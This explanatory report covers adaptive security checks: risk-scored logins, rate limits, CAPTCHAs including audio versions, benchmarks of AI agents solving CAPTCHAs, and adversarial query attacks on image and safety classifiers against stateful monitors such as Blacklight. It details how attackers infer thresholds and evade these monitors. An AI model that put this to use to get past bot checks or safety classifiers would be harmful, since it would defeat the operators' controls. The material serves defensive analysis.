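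The choice of check can matter more than the exact threshold. Suppose a system responds to 99% of targeted attacks with a text-message check, which stops 76% of them. The system then stops about 75% of all targeted attacks. Lowering the threshold to catch 99.9% of attacks would add less than one percentage point, while honest users would face many more checks. Replacing the text message with a phone prompt that stops 90% would raise the total to 89%.

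Strong checks also keep honest people out, at least for a while. In *New research*, a summary on Google's security blog, Thomas and Moscicki (2019) report that 38% of users in an experiment didn't have their phone with them when Google asked for it, and another 34% couldn't recall their backup email address. According to Doerfler and colleagues, fewer than half of the logins that triggered a check succeeded in the same session, but 97.3% of users got into their accounts within a week.

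Sites often offer several checks because some users have no phone available. If an attacker can choose among them, the set can't stop more attackers than its weakest check. At Google's rates, a site that lets people choose between a text message and naming their last login location could stop at most 10% of phishers, even though the text message alone stops 96%.

Google therefore picks the strongest check that the owner should be able to pass, rather than letting the person logging in choose. If the account has a phone attached, Google allows only checks that use a device. If not, it falls back on the backup email address, then on questions, and then on proof of access to any phone. Someone who fails a check can't move down to a weaker kind, so intruders gain nothing by failing deliberately. This also means that an honest user without a phone may have to wait until they are back at a familiar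 computer.

Overall, Google's system stopped more than 99.99% of automated attempts and 92% of attempts that began with phishing. The 92% is lower than the 99% for phone prompts partly because some accounts had no phone attached and some hijackers never faced a check.

Attackers can also try password recovery. *Who is Trying to Access My Account?* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study of 239 popular sites by Li and colleagues. On 81.1% of the sites, anyone who controlled the owner's email account could take over the site account without any other proof. Protecting the login page does little good if attackers can bypass it through password recovery. Google accepts weaker proofs for recovery in some cases, but it asks for several in a row and blocks attempts from high-risk devices and networks.

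In a 2018 talk, Milka, a Google security engineer, presented evidence that attackers had adapted to these checks by collecting data about victims' risk profiles along with answers to the checks. An attacker who imitates a victim's usual location and browser may be able to stay below the threshold and avoid the check.

### Why every failed login gets the same message

The *Authentication Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, tells sites to answer every failed login with the same generic message, whether the password is wrong, the account doesn't exist or the site has locked it. Password reset pages should follow the same rule. If the messages differ, an attacker can find out which email addresses on a long list have accounts and guess passwords only for those. On a dating or medical site, the existence of an account may itself be private. The EU rule on failed payment authentication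 relies on similar reasoning.

Many sites ignore this advice. Georgia Tech's *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* (2023) reports that 5,900 of 31,000 login pages, or 19%, revealed whether an account existed. The researchers traced much of the problem to the default messages of popular software such as WordPress, so a few changes to those defaults could fix thousands of sites.

Uniform messages inconvenience people who have forgotten which email address they used, because the site doesn't show that they entered the wrong one. The site can email the explanation to that address, where only its owner can read it.

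A step-up check partly undoes this protection because it confirms that the password is correct, much as a soft decline suggests that a card is live. A site has no reason to ask for a code after rejecting a password, and Google shows no check after a wrong one. Doerfler and colleagues caution that some of the bots in their data may have been testing passwords without trying to pass the check. An attacker who does this doesn't get into the account but does confirm the password, which may work on another site that has no second check. The defender gains information too. If someone enters the right password from an unknown device and then abandons the check, the site has good reason to warn the owner and ask for a new password.

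### Limits on guessing, and attackers who lock out the owner

Uniform messages make guessing less efficient, but stopping it requires a limit on failed attempts. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US federal agencies, allow at most 100 consecutive failures for each authenticator (a means of proving identity, such as a password or an app that generates codes) on an account. The site must then disable the authenticator until the owner reconnects it to the account. Agencies may set a lower limit.

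NIST chose a limit of 100 guesses to balance the chance of a lucky guess against the trouble of recovering an account. An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has a 0.01% chance of success. The same number of guesses is much more likely to succeed against a password, because many people choose the same few passwords. NIST has stricter rules for fingerprints and faces. After five failures, or ten if the system can detect fakes, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt.

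OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a standard for checking the security of web applications, sets a much looser limit of up to 100 failed attempts per account per hour, or 2,400 a day. Most sites don't meet even this limit. A Georgia Tech study of 18,000 sites found that only about 25–30% limited login attempts at all.

As with payment cards, strangers can use a strict limit to lock out the owner, here by entering the username and enough wrong passwords. Someone could lock a rival bidder out of an auction in its last minutes this way. OWASP's *DoS Testing* accordingly treats locking customers' accounts as denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable to its users. Raising the limit from five wrong passwords to 100 mainly helps people who mistype. It does little to prevent deliberate lockouts, because a program can send 100 wrong passwords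 almost as easily as five.

Slowing login attempts works better than locking the account. If the wait starts at one second and doubles after each failure, a person who makes three mistakes waits seven seconds in total, while 20 failures take about 12 days. But if the wait applies to the whole account, an attacker's failures also delay the owner. The site can avoid this by refusing further attempts only from new devices, so the owner can still log in on their usual laptop. OWASP lists such restrictions among the possible defences, along with temporary lockouts and CAPTCHAs. The owner still can't log in from a new phone during an attack, but this is much less disruptive than a complete lockout.

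NIST also recommends that a site disregard earlier failures once the owner logs in successfully. This keeps old mistakes from adding up to a lockout. But the count may never reach 100 if the failures are spread out between the owner's logins, so a site needs some other way to detect slow guessing.

Adding failed attempts to the risk score can backfire. When Wiefling and colleagues tried it on the Telenor data, honest users faced more checks for the same level of protection against three of the four kinds of attacker they modelled. A stranger's wrong guesses raise the score of the account under attack, so they can trigger extra checks for the owner long before the guesses reach any limit.

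### Alerts and other responses since 2025

Many sites respond to a suspicious login only by notifying the owner. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gavazzi and colleagues, which found that about 22% of 208 popular sites blocked suspicious attempts. Wei and colleagues themselves tested 251 popular websites, collected 161 notifications about account access, and surveyed 258 people in the United States about such messages.

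In the survey, 46% suspected the notifications might be phishing, and 36% were unsure how to respond. About 65% said they would log in to look for suspicious activity and do nothing more if they found none. An alert without a step-up check may therefore fail to protect the account, even if the owner reads it. In an earlier study of login notifications, Markert and colleagues (2024) found that only 1% of participants suspected phishing. The two studies used different messages, and the earlier one relied on open-ended questions, so the difference doesn't show that trust has fallen sharply.

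In the survey, 79% of users wanted to know why the site had sent the notification, but only 37% of the messages gave a reason. Users' wish for a reason conflicts with the 2020 study's warning that attackers can learn how a system works from detailed alerts. A vague reason such as "new device" would help most account owners and reveal little, and the login page itself can omit the reason.

Recent proposals add steps between allowing and blocking. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) recommends that a site first silently log a suspicious attempt, then demand a step-up check, and temporarily lock the account if the suspicion grows. Silent logging reveals nothing to an attacker, but it doesn't keep the attacker out. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) proposes limiting what a user can do after a doubtful login. A bank could, for example,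 show a customer's balance but refuse to add a new payee until the customer passes another check. The owner can still do something useful without a phone, and an intruder can do less damage.

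## CAPTCHAs: adjustable difficulty and accessible alternatives

A login system can compare a visitor with the account's history, but a person opening a new account has none. To stop programs from registering thousands of accounts or posting spam, many sites use a CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart), a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for programs.

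### From one puzzle for everyone to a risk score

Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service of this kind, has had three versions. *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018) gives Google's account of them. In the first, every visitor had to read distorted text and type it into a box. In the second, Google used many other signals to judge whether a visitor was human, and about half of users passed with a single click. The third shows no puzzle and instead gives the website a score.

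The second version, introduced in 2014, made the difficulty adjustable. A visitor clicks a box marked "I'm not a robot", and Google estimates how likely the visitor is to be human from details of the browser and the visitor's earlier use of Google services. Trusted visitors get a tick and can continue, while less trusted ones have to solve a puzzle, such as picking out the images that match a sample. Visitors who request many puzzles in a short time, or keep getting them wrong, get harder ones.

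### What the difficulty gave away

This design kept the risk score secret but gave every visitor a rough idea of it, because visitors Google trusted only had to click once, while those it didn't trust got a hard puzzle. In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis showed that an outsider could compare the puzzles that different requests received and work out which signals affected the score.

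The researchers found an easy way to look trustworthy to Google, and their program then collected between 52,000 and 60,000 one-click passes a day from a single internet address. Google's rate limit blocked the fastest runs but still allowed these totals. At the going rate of $2 per 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs, the passes would have sold for more than $100 a day.

Google also penalised failure only lightly. Several wrong answers in a row led to harder puzzles for a while, but even a week of hourly wrong answers had no lasting effect on the browser cookie that Google used to recognise a visitor. In Debenedetti and colleagues' formula, the extra cost of a flagged query was close to zero.

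Google gave its hardest puzzles, heavily distorted text, to some of the visitors it found most suspicious. People find such text difficult, but software could already read it. Sivakorn and colleagues suspected that Google meant these puzzles for workers at companies that solve CAPTCHAs for a fee. The puzzles would have suited that purpose, but a program that aroused suspicion could also receive one and solve it.

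Google also accepted many answers that contained one mistake, because some of the images were so small that even people couldn't tell what they showed. The researchers realized from this that they didn't need a perfect answer, and adjusted their program accordingly. In a simulation with 700 saved puzzles, their best setup chose exactly the right images 40.2% of the time, but up to 61.2% of its answers would have passed under Google's rule.

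The researchers sent the same 700 puzzles to a paid solving service that used human workers. Of the workers' answers, 321 passed, including 258 that were exactly right. Requiring exact answers would therefore have cut the program's passes by about a third and the workers' by about a fifth. The workers are only a rough stand-in for ordinary visitors, but the comparison suggests that accepting inexact answers helped software more than people.

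The program solved 70.78% of 2,235 image puzzles on Google's live service, taking about 19 seconds for each. It also solved 83.5% of 200 image puzzles from Facebook, which used them to check people who sent suspicious links. After the researchers reported their findings, Google changed its risk analysis to stop the mass collection of one-click passes. It also stopped allowing mistakes and removed the sample image that showed visitors what to look for. The researchers heard of no changes at Facebook.

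Both of Google's changes also made the puzzle harder for people. A visitor who misjudged one blurry picture now had to start again.

### The audio alternative

Blind people can't solve image puzzles, so reCAPTCHA lets visitors switch to an audio version, in which they listen to a recording and type what they hear.

A website's operator can't tell which visitors are blind, and asking for proof would be intrusive and slow. The audio CAPTCHA is therefore open to everyone, including attackers, and passing it counts as passing the whole check. As with login checks, a set of alternatives is only as strong as the weakest one. Google can choose which login check to require because it knows whether an account has a phone attached, but it doesn't know whether an anonymous visitor can see.

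Audio puzzles have long failed to keep programs out. *The failure of noise based non continuous audio captchas* reports that a program solved 49% of Microsoft's and 45% of Yahoo's, and was often more accurate than people. The researchers considered a 1% success rate enough for an attacker, because a program can make hundreds of attempts at almost no cost. In 2012, another group solved more than 99% of reCAPTCHA's audio puzzles. Google revised the puzzles twice, and the group still solved about 60% each time.

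In the best-known study, *unCaptcha* (2017), Bock, Patel and colleagues built an automated system that solved 85.15% of reCAPTCHA's most difficult audio puzzles in an average of 5.42 seconds. The recordings lasted about 19 seconds, so Google was accepting answers before anyone could have finished listening. The researchers also found no limit on how many new audio puzzles a visitor could request.

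The audio version had its own allowance for mistakes, since a visitor needed only nine of the ten spoken digits. The effect is easy to calculate if errors on different digits are independent:

chance of passing = *p*¹⁰ + 10 × *p*⁹ × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance of recognising one digit. The program recognised 93.41% of digits, so it had about a 51% chance of getting all ten right and an 86% chance of getting at least nine. The second figure is close to what the researchers measured. Requiring all ten would have stopped many more of the program's attempts, but it would also have lowered the pass rate of a person who hears 95% of digits correctly from 91% to 60%.

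The researchers told Google about the problem in March 2017, the day after they had a working prototype. Google replied that it knew of the weaknesses and was working on a fix. By July, it had improved its detection of automated browsers for the audio puzzle. It later replaced the digits with spoken phrases, but these were slightly easier for the researchers' program. An updated version solved them about 90% of the time by December 2018, according to the University of Maryland's *unCaptcha* project page.

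Making a recording noisier or longer usually makes it harder for people as well as programs. Bock and colleagues proposed spoken instructions instead, such as asking the visitor to type one word but not another. They hoped programs would struggle to understand the task, but today's AI models can easily follow such instructions.

By default, reCAPTCHA gave its hardest puzzles to people with no record of using Google's services. A blind person who avoided those services for privacy reasons would have had to identify ten distorted spoken digits, while a sighted Gmail user might only have had to click a box.

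### A score that only the website sees

With the third version of reCAPTCHA, Google began sending its judgement to the website instead of showing it to the visitor, and let the website decide how to respond. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* describes 11 possible score levels, of which sites get only four by default: 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Some scores also come with a reason, such as the visitor behaving like an automated agent or unusually high traffic from the same source.

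An attacker who alters a detail of a request therefore no longer gets the quick feedback of the second version, where a hard puzzle could turn into a single click. Sites also choose their own thresholds, so what an attacker learns on one site may be wrong on the next. Liu suggests that sites combine the score with information Google doesn't have, such as a customer's past purchases. On a site that does this, an attacker who is clearly refused still can't tell whether the reCAPTCHA score was the cause.

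The site's reaction can still roughly reveal the score, for example if a shop asks for a phone code only when the score is below 0.5. Subtler reactions, such as sending a suspected bot to a decoy page, reveal less because the attacker may not notice them for some time.

Hiding the score also disadvantages honest visitors. An image puzzle is annoying, but it lets a person whom Google has misjudged show that they are human, which a person with a low score can't do unless the website provides a way. Errors are especially likely on a new installation, because scores in the first seven days may differ from later ones. Google suggests that sites first watch the scores without acting on them, then choose a threshold.

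### People and bots compared

Puzzles remain common, and people are not very good at them. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023) compared people with bots on several types. People's accuracy ranged from 50% to 85%, depending on the type, while bots' ranged from 85% to 100%, with most results above 96%. Bots were also significantly faster on every type except reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, which took bots 17.5 seconds and people 18. People took 22 seconds when the image puzzle was part of a realistic task.

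If these rates hold on a real site, a CAPTCHA can increase the share of bots among those who get through. Suppose half of all attempts come from bots, and 96% of the bots but only 85% of the people pass on the first try. Bots would then make up 53% of those who pass.

Sivakorn and colleagues cite reports that people solved more than 200 million reCAPTCHA puzzles a day. People in the 2023 study took between 9 and 15 seconds to solve distorted text. At that speed, 200 million puzzles would take roughly 500,000 to 830,000 hours a day. The spread of one-click passes has probably reduced that total a good deal since.

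Searles and colleagues followed up with a field study, *Dazed & Confused* (2023), in which more than 3,600 people used reCAPTCHA v2 on a real website over 13 months. People got better at the checkbox with practice. Their solving times differed between creating an account and recovering a password, and with their level of education. A site that treats unusually slow answers as suspicious would therefore flag some people just because of the task they were doing. The researchers compared participants by college major, so the participants were largely from a university, and older people may well need longer. The researchers concluded that websites should stop using reCAPTCHA v2 and similar technology.

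### How well AI agents solve CAPTCHAs

The bots in these comparisons were mostly purpose-built programs, whereas an AI agent is a general model that operates a browser for a user and encounters CAPTCHAs along the way. In May 2025, such agents were still much worse than people at solving them. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 types of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3%, and even the best agent, OpenAI's o3, fell well short. The most expensive agent cost $94.60 to test and solved 5%.

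A year later, the best agent could solve most standard puzzles. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in a simulated browser. They then made the test more realistic by adding distracting material to the page, making the puzzles harder, or counting a correct answer only if the agent's clicks and drags fitted the task.

| Model | Plain puzzle | Cluttered page | Harder puzzle | Manner of solving also checked |
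|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The drop is real, even though the last two columns cover only some of the ten types. On the eight types for which the researchers checked how the model solved them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.0% without that check.

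Distorted text no longer stops leading models. Four of the five that Song and colleagues tested read it perfectly, and the fifth scored 97.75%. Clicking a series of icons in the right order was much harder, and even Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5% of the time. Agents often failed because they clicked or dragged to slightly the wrong place after identifying the right target.

The last column is the most encouraging for defenders, but a low success rate helps only if the site also limits attempts. An agent that passes 23.8% of the time has a 56% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. At Gemini's 45%, the chance is 83%. The study also doesn't show how many honest people would fail the same check. Someone who uses a keyboard or screen reader instead of a mouse produces an unusual pattern of actions, so a site could easily mistake them for a bot.

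Reports about models released since the benchmark conflict. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, describes an episode from an Anthropic security report in which one of the company's most capable Claude models had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. It kept reviewing the same images until the puzzle expired. In the same month, Shim (2026), in *AI Passes the "Human Check" Too*, a Korean article from the news agency Yonhap, reported that an AI had completed all 48 stages of a puzzle based on CAPTCHAs. Both are single cases, but they are consistent with the benchmark's uneven results, in which the same model could solve nearly every puzzle of one type and fail almost half of another.

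The expired puzzle shows that a time limit can stop a slow agent. The limit can also stop a person with a tremor or poor eyesight, and it doesn't stop a fast program or a paid human solver. An agent's failure at a puzzle is therefore weak evidence that the site is safe from determined attackers, who can choose whichever method works best.

### What operators use instead

Google now treats the puzzle as a last resort. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced a broader service that checks most visitors in the background. The service also no longer treats every program as unwelcome, because an AI agent may be shopping for a real customer. Site owners can see which agents visit and write rules based on the risk score, the type of automation and the agent's identity.

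The last of these requires agents to identify themselves in a way that is hard to fake. *Instead of picture puzzles*, an article from the German technology publisher Heise, explains that Google is adopting emerging standards under which an agent proves its origin cryptographically. A shop could let a verified agent look up prices and stock but apply stricter rules when the agent opens a customer's account or tries to pay. An honest agent then has no reason to pretend to be human, which should make the programs that still do easier to pick out.

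If the service suspects fraud, the site can show a QR code that a person has to scan with a phone. The code reveals as much about the threshold as the old image puzzle did, because it also appears only when a request looks suspicious. But knowing the threshold helps an attacker less if passing the check is expensive. Google says the code should make automated fraud unprofitable. It also reports that the service reduces account takeovers by 51% on average, but that figure covers the whole system, so it is weak evidence of the QR code's own effect.

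### Who gets shut out

Security teams have reason to want the audio puzzle removed, because programs can solve it faster than the image puzzle. Counting failed attempts, the 2017 audio solver needed about 6.4 seconds of work per successful pass, compared with about 27 seconds for the 2016 image solver. Google had since made the image puzzles harder, so the real gap was probably wider.

Removing the audio version would have had a limited effect, because attackers could pay people to solve the image puzzles instead. Paid workers solved these for $2 per 1,000, so removing the audio route would have added at most about $2,000 to the cost of a million fake accounts. That might deter someone who earns almost nothing from each account, but it would hardly deter a thief who expects to take hundreds of dollars from a single victim.

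Removing the audio version would bring even less benefit now that a general AI agent can solve 90% of plain visual puzzles, and it would still shut blind people out of every site that made the puzzle compulsory. Sites can instead reduce the risk from the audio version by counting failed attempts at both versions together, limiting requests for new recordings, and restricting what a new account can do in its first days, whichever puzzle its owner solved. These limits inconvenience people who mishear a recording, but they don't exclude an entire group.

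The replacements exclude different people. A QR code requires a smartphone with a working camera, and a blind person may have trouble finding the code on the screen and pointing the phone at it. Even people who own a phone often don't have it nearby, as Google's login experiment showed. In *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, Kushnir (2026) argues that the check would also let Google decide which devices are acceptable on the web. He compares it to Web Environment Integrity, a proposal for verifying visitors' devices that Google dropped in 2023 after objections from standards bodies. Kushnir writes for a company that sells a competing CAPTCHA. But Google's announcement doesn't specify which phones will work, so people with old or unusual devices can't tell from it whether theirs will.

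A site could offer these people another route, such as a link sent by email. This has the same problem as the audio puzzle, since attackers can open email accounts too.

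## Image classifiers: random noise, query memory and the cost of being flagged

Image classifiers are useful for measuring how well limits and randomness protect against attacks, because researchers can run both the attack and the defence on their own computers, count every query, and try the same attack against several defences. Researchers who study logins and CAPTCHAs from outside have to infer how a company scores its visitors.

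The attacks in these experiments produce adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that change the classifier's label but not how a person would describe them. Someone could use one to get a banned picture past a social network's filter. Most of the test classifiers only name the object in a photo, so getting one to label a dog as a cat stands in for getting a filter to label an indecent image as harmless. The researchers cap the size of the alteration because otherwise an attacker could send a different picture.

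### Attacks that see only the label

In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to get past a classifier, and Nelson and colleagues later answered this for convex classifiers. The number depends partly on how much the attacker learns from each answer. Many image classifiers return a confidence score along with the label. The score changes a little with almost every alteration to the image, so an attacker who sees it can tell which alterations bring the image closer to a different label.

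Withholding the scores looked like a promising defence because the label stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary. In 2018, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge presented an attack that needed only the label. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, it took more than 100,000 queries to work reliably, and later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories, a method from 2018 needed a median of 9,731 queries and one from 2020 needed 1,752. Under a different measure of how much the image had changed, the most efficient attack needed 328.

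Under a rate limit of 1,000 queries a day, 100,000 queries take 100 days, but 328 take less than a day.

### Remembering earlier queries

These attacks have to send many nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used this difference to build a defence that examines a user's series of queries. This is a form of batch-level monitoring, which means looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. AI companies also apply it to conversations with their models. Chen and colleagues' system has three steps:

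1. **Store a fingerprint.** A neural network reduces each image to 256 numbers. Images that look alike to a person get similar numbers, even if one is slightly rotated or brighter. The system keeps the numbers for a limited time, separately for each account.
2. **Compare new images.** For each new image, the system calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar images from the same account.
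3. **Act on near-duplicates.** If the average distance is below a threshold, the system treats the query as part of an attack and can close the account.

The researchers set the threshold so that the system would wrongly flag 0.1% of ordinary images. They ran two existing attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images. One attack took an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections, and the other took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both succeeded every time, so the defence deters an attacker only if each detection is a serious burden, for example because the attacker has to open a new account.

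Both attacks triggered a detection about once every 51 queries. That is almost the highest possible rate, because the system needs 50 earlier images for its comparison and clears its memory after each detection.

Chen and colleagues also tried to beat their own defence by disguising the similarity between queries. The most effective version succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average. An attacker could avoid these detections by waiting for the stored fingerprints to expire, but if the system kept them for 100 hours, a single adversarial example would take more than a year. If the system instead kept each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out the old ones by paying for new ones. The researchers estimated this would cost about $1,500 at commercial prices, compared with $20 without the defence. Storage would cost the operator at most 14 cents per user per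 month.

When the system closes an account, the attacker also learns that the latest image was too similar to earlier ones. The researchers calculated that an attacker could learn up to about 5.6 bits per closed account about how the system measures similarity. They expected an attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn enough this way. Waiting to close the account until the number of queries reached the next power of two would reduce the leak to at most 4.4 bits. But the attacker could keep sending queries in the meantime, so an ordinary attack might need only half as many accounts.

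### Sharing the memory across accounts

Chen and colleagues' defence is weaker when new accounts are cheap. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that attackers have plenty of accounts and internet addresses. The system it describes, also called Blacklight, stores the fingerprints of all users' images together, so an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts.

Blacklight's fingerprints are also faster to compare. Blacklight first rounds the colour values, which removes tiny alterations. It then divides the image into thousands of short, overlapping strips and turns each strip into a code that is impractical to reverse. A secret value, which the operator changes regularly, prevents attackers from calculating the codes themselves. A CIFAR-10 image produces 3,053 codes, and Blacklight keeps 50 of them. If more than 25 match the codes of any stored image, Blacklight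 rejects the query. It can compare an image with 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds, and the fingerprints of a million images take up about two gigabytes.

Li and colleagues ran five attacks on four image classifiers, and Blacklight detected all of them. On average, it detected four of the attacks after two to seven queries and the fifth, whose early changes to its images were less repetitive, after 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Some would have failed even without Blacklight, but the typical attack on an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier needed 760 to 6,447 queries, depending on the method.

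The same attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against Chen and colleagues' system if the attacker could keep opening accounts. The system detected fewer than 2% of the attack queries, as expected if each new account can make about 50 queries before one is detected.

An attacker can also wait for the operator to clear Blacklight's memory, which might happen once a day to save space. The fastest attack that Li and colleagues tested this way would have taken about three years.

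The researchers chose to reject detected queries because an honest user who is flagged then loses only one answer. They also considered banning the account and returning misleading answers. A ban is a harsh penalty for an honest user and barely hinders an attacker who has other accounts. Misleading answers take more work to produce, and any correct answer among them can still help the attacker.

Blacklight wrongly rejected fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images, but those images came from standard research datasets, in which near-duplicates are rare. On a real service, people upload several shots of the same scene, and thousands of users may share the same meme. Blacklight compares images across all accounts, so it could reject many of these legitimate uploads unless the operator makes exceptions.

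### What the rejections gave away

A rejection gives an attacker a third answer, in addition to the classifier's "harmful" and "harmless". It shows which images the memory flags as too similar, though it reveals nothing about the classifier's decision boundary. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested whether attackers could use that information to adapt. They examined Blacklight, Chen and colleagues' system and two similar defences, one of which detects malware.

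In their standard form, all six existing attacks failed every time against Blacklight. After Feng and colleagues adapted them to use the rejections as feedback, the best one succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% on ImageNet and on a collection of celebrity faces. The query memory stayed on throughout, and the adapted attacks worked without advance knowledge of which defence was in use.

Blacklight made attacks slower. One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries without it and about 1,500 with it. Commercial image services charge $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest added cost was about $18.

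An operator still gains something by hiding confidence scores, even though label-only attacks exist. When the attacker wanted ImageNet photos to receive one particular wrong label and could see the scores, the best attack on Blacklight succeeded every time, with an average of 10,551 queries. With labels only, the two comparable attacks succeeded half the time, and their successful runs averaged 27,620 and 37,924 queries.

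Newer attacks also need fewer accounts to get past Chen and colleagues' defence. The best attack in 2019 needed about 97, but Feng and colleagues found that two faster attacks needed only two or three, because they used an average of 67 and 146 queries and each account allowed about 50. These attacks succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong label, while those aiming for a particular one still needed 18 to 21 accounts. A safety classifier that answers only "harmful" or "harmless" has just one wrong label for each input, so two or three accounts is probably the better estimate for it.

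Simple repairs did not help much. When the researchers made Blacklight stricter, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they combined Blacklight with another memory defence, the six attacks succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time. When they replaced Blacklight's fingerprints with two established alternatives, one of them from Facebook, one attack had success rates of 99% and 96%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) examines the trade-off between detection and false positives.

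Blacklight can also protect text classifiers. In a test on film reviews, it cut the success rate of a synonym-swapping attack from 100% to 0%. An adapted attack succeeded 78% of the time but had to change more of the text, altering 20% of the words on average. Changing that many words may spoil a message that has to persuade someone or give accurate instructions.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a defence could avoid visible rejections by giving random answers to suspected attackers. They point out that an attacker might recognise the random answers by their pattern. A random answer could also mislabel an image that the attacker hasn't altered, which would give the attacker what they wanted.

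### How much random answers slow an attacker

At least ten yes/no answers are necessary to locate a threshold among 1,000 positions if every answer is correct. Now suppose that a system reverses a fraction *p* of its answers at random. Each answer then carries at most

1 − H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

H(*p*) measures the uncertainty that the random reversals add. Dividing the necessary 9.97 bits by the bits per answer gives the approximate number of answers an attacker needs to locate the threshold reliably:

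| Answers reversed | Most information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 53 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 343 |
| 50% | 0 bits | No number is enough |

The attacker needs only a finite number of queries unless the answers are pure coin flips, which would make the classifier useless to everyone. Much less noise is enough to harm honest users. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day, reversing 10% of its answers wrongly blocks 100,000 of them, while the attacker has to send just nine extra queries. It also lets through 10% of the harmful requests that the classifier would have caught.

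An operator can reduce this damage by randomizing only near the threshold, where an attacker sends many queries and few honest requests fall.

If the system draws new random noise for every query, an attacker can repeat a query and take the majority answer. When the noise reverses 10% of answers, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five 0.9%. New noise also helps honest users, because a second try will probably correct a mistake.

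If the system instead ties the noise to the input, the same image always gets the same answer, so an attacker learns nothing by repeating a query. But an honest user whose photo gets a wrong answer will get it every time. Fixed noise is also less effective against an attacker who can get similar information from slightly different images, unless the system recognises them as near-duplicates.

### Random noise in experiments

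Researchers have mostly tested defences that add noise to the image rather than reverse the classifier's answer. A little noise rarely changes the label of a clear picture of a dog. But an attacker has to compare the answers for two almost identical images, and the noise can hide the small difference between the images.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that adding a little noise to the input neutralizes most query-based attacks while almost preserving the classifier's accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that this overestimates the protection small noise gives, because attackers can respond by making larger changes between queries. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, the attack almost always succeeded when the attacker's changes were as large as the defender's noise.

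In their analysis, the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's changes determines how well the defence works. If α is that ratio, the upper bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to

(α + √2/2)²

This bound is about six times as high as without noise when the noise is as large as the attacker's changes (α = 1), and about 230 times as high when the noise is ten times as large. An upper bound doesn't guarantee that a real attack will take that long, but the experiments followed the same pattern. Attackers can't overcome the noise simply by making ever larger changes, because larger changes make their measurements less accurate. On ImageNet, making the changes five times as large raised the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

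Qin and colleagues tested seven attacks with at most 10,000 queries per image and let the attackers repeat queries and average the results. The table shows the lowest and highest failure rates among these attacks, and the accuracy on ordinary images.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attacks that failed | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 0–6% | 74.9% | 0–28% |
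| Noise | 93.6% | 5–69% | 73.0% | 10–61% |
| More noise, after extra training on noisy images | 92.4% | 38–87% | 71.2% | 15–76% |
| Training on adversarial examples, no noise | 89.5% | 48–86% | 61.6% | 16–82% |
| Training on adversarial examples, plus noise | 87.4% | 73–92% | 58.2% | 39–95% |

Noise alone nearly doubles the error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, from 3.4% to 6.4%. The strongest combination of defenses stops most attacks but misclassifies about one in eight ordinary images. On ImageNet, it misclassifies more than four in ten.

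Attackers can choose their method, as they can with login checks and CAPTCHAs, so the lowest failure rate in each range matters most.

Averaging repeated queries helped attackers less than one might expect from the arithmetic for reversed answers. One attack on CIFAR-10 failed 48.4% of the time without repetition and 34.2% of the time with ten repetitions, even with ten times as many queries. Because the noise is added to the image, the average reflects the classifier's answers to a neighbourhood of similar images rather than to the exact image the attacker sent. Other attacks gained more. The failure rate of one fell from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 with no increase in the query limit.

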